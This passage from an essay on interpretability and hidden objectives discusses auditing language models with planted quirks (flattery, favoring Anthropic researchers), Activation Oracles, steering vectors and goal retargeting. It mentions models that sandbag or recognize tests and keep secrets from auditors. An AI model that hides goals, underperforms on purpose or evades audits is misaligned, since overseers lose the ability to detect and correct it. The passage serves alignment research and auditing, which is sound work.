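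These results give little evidence about whether the models contain objectives. The planted behaviors include becoming increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation and flattering the user, and a model could do either without representing any outcome. An auditor who names the behavior has learned what the model tends to do, and can succeed even if the model stores no objective.

### Strategies that work without a search process

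Behavioral testing requires no assumptions about structure, and it beat the alternatives in AuditBench, but it can miss behaviors that appear only under specific conditions. One of the planted behaviors was to give only positive feedback, but only to researchers from Anthropic, the AI company. Ordinary conversation rarely exposed it. The investigator usually succeeded once it could make the model write the user's lines, because the model then produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic. Without that hint, a tester would have had to guess that the user's employer mattered. Testing also fails against a system that recognizes tests, and Sheshadri and colleagues cite work in which access to inputs and outputs alone wasn't enough to identify models that were underperforming on purpose.

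Another strategy is to read particular concepts from a model's internal states. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trained language models to answer questions in plain English about another model's activations, and the trained models could reveal a secret word that the other model was keeping. Reading concepts can help even when the tools are weak. The commenter who doubted Wentworth's assumption about search gave the example of a debate between two AI systems, in which one points out that the other is thinking about synthesizing pathogens. That information would be useful even if no one could find a search process, but a tool that recognizes only a few concepts doesn't help with retargeting.

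Concept reading doesn't show what role a concept plays. A model might represent pathogens because it is about to refuse a request. In a system with a modular search, an engineer could check whether the concept was in the goal, in a plan or in the model of the world. The tool that reads the concepts can also fail. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) found that further training on the activations of secret-keeping models can leave an oracle with blind spots for particular concepts, although one would expect the training to make it a better specialist.

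Researchers can also strengthen or weaken a tendency by adding a vector to the activations or subtracting one. This doesn't require a stored goal, but it also doesn't determine what the system will then pursue. Subtracting the cheese vector made the maze network much less likely to go for cheese, but adding it had no effect. In AuditBench, steering toward honesty often made models admit to misalignment that they didn't have, which gave the investigator false leads.

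### What a proof or a disproof would change

A proof of the agent structure conjecture would be useful to interpretability only if it gave engineers something to look for inside the network. A theorem that compact, competent policies almost always contain a modular search with a goal input would do this, but a theorem that an objective is recoverable from behavior, like the existing theorems about world models, would not. Given the first kind of theorem, researchers who failed to find the module would have reason to blame their tools, and it would make sense to concentrate on locating it and learning how it encodes goals. Dovetail's *Defining agents* expresses hope for a formal criterion that would help with this. The guarantee would also have to be strong enough to be useful. If Altair's ε were 0.95 for a real network, the theorem would guarantee an agent structure of only 0.05 out of 1.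 A claim about almost all policies would also allow for the rare one that hides its goal, which is the one auditors worry about most.

A disproof would matter if it covered the policies that training actually produces. Flint's tangled planner is already a candidate counterexample, but nobody has shown that gradient descent would find anything like it. If someone did show that ordinary training yields competent systems with no separable search or goal, there would be nothing to retarget in those systems, and effort should move to reading concepts, cataloging heuristics and testing more widely. Developers might worry less about a system that relentlessly pursues one outcome, but they would also lose the best basis for predicting untested behavior, since a loose collection of heuristics has no goal from which to infer what it will do.

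While the question is open, it makes sense to favor work that is useful whether or not networks contain an explicit search process or objective, such as causal tests of particular concepts, searches for substeps like evaluation, and audits of models whose quirks nobody planted. Retargeting is unlikely to work on networks trained on a single goal, such as the maze network. Researchers can test it with fairly little effort on systems that receive many goals. They can edit the goal in one situation and check whether the system competently pursues the new goal in other situations, and they can include goals it never trained on.

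If a language model plans in writing, anyone can already change its goal by changing the prompt. Access to the internal goal is useful mainly when the model may be pursuing something the prompt doesn't mention. None of the 12 extra tools beat plain conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points on the AuditBench models that were hardest to audit.
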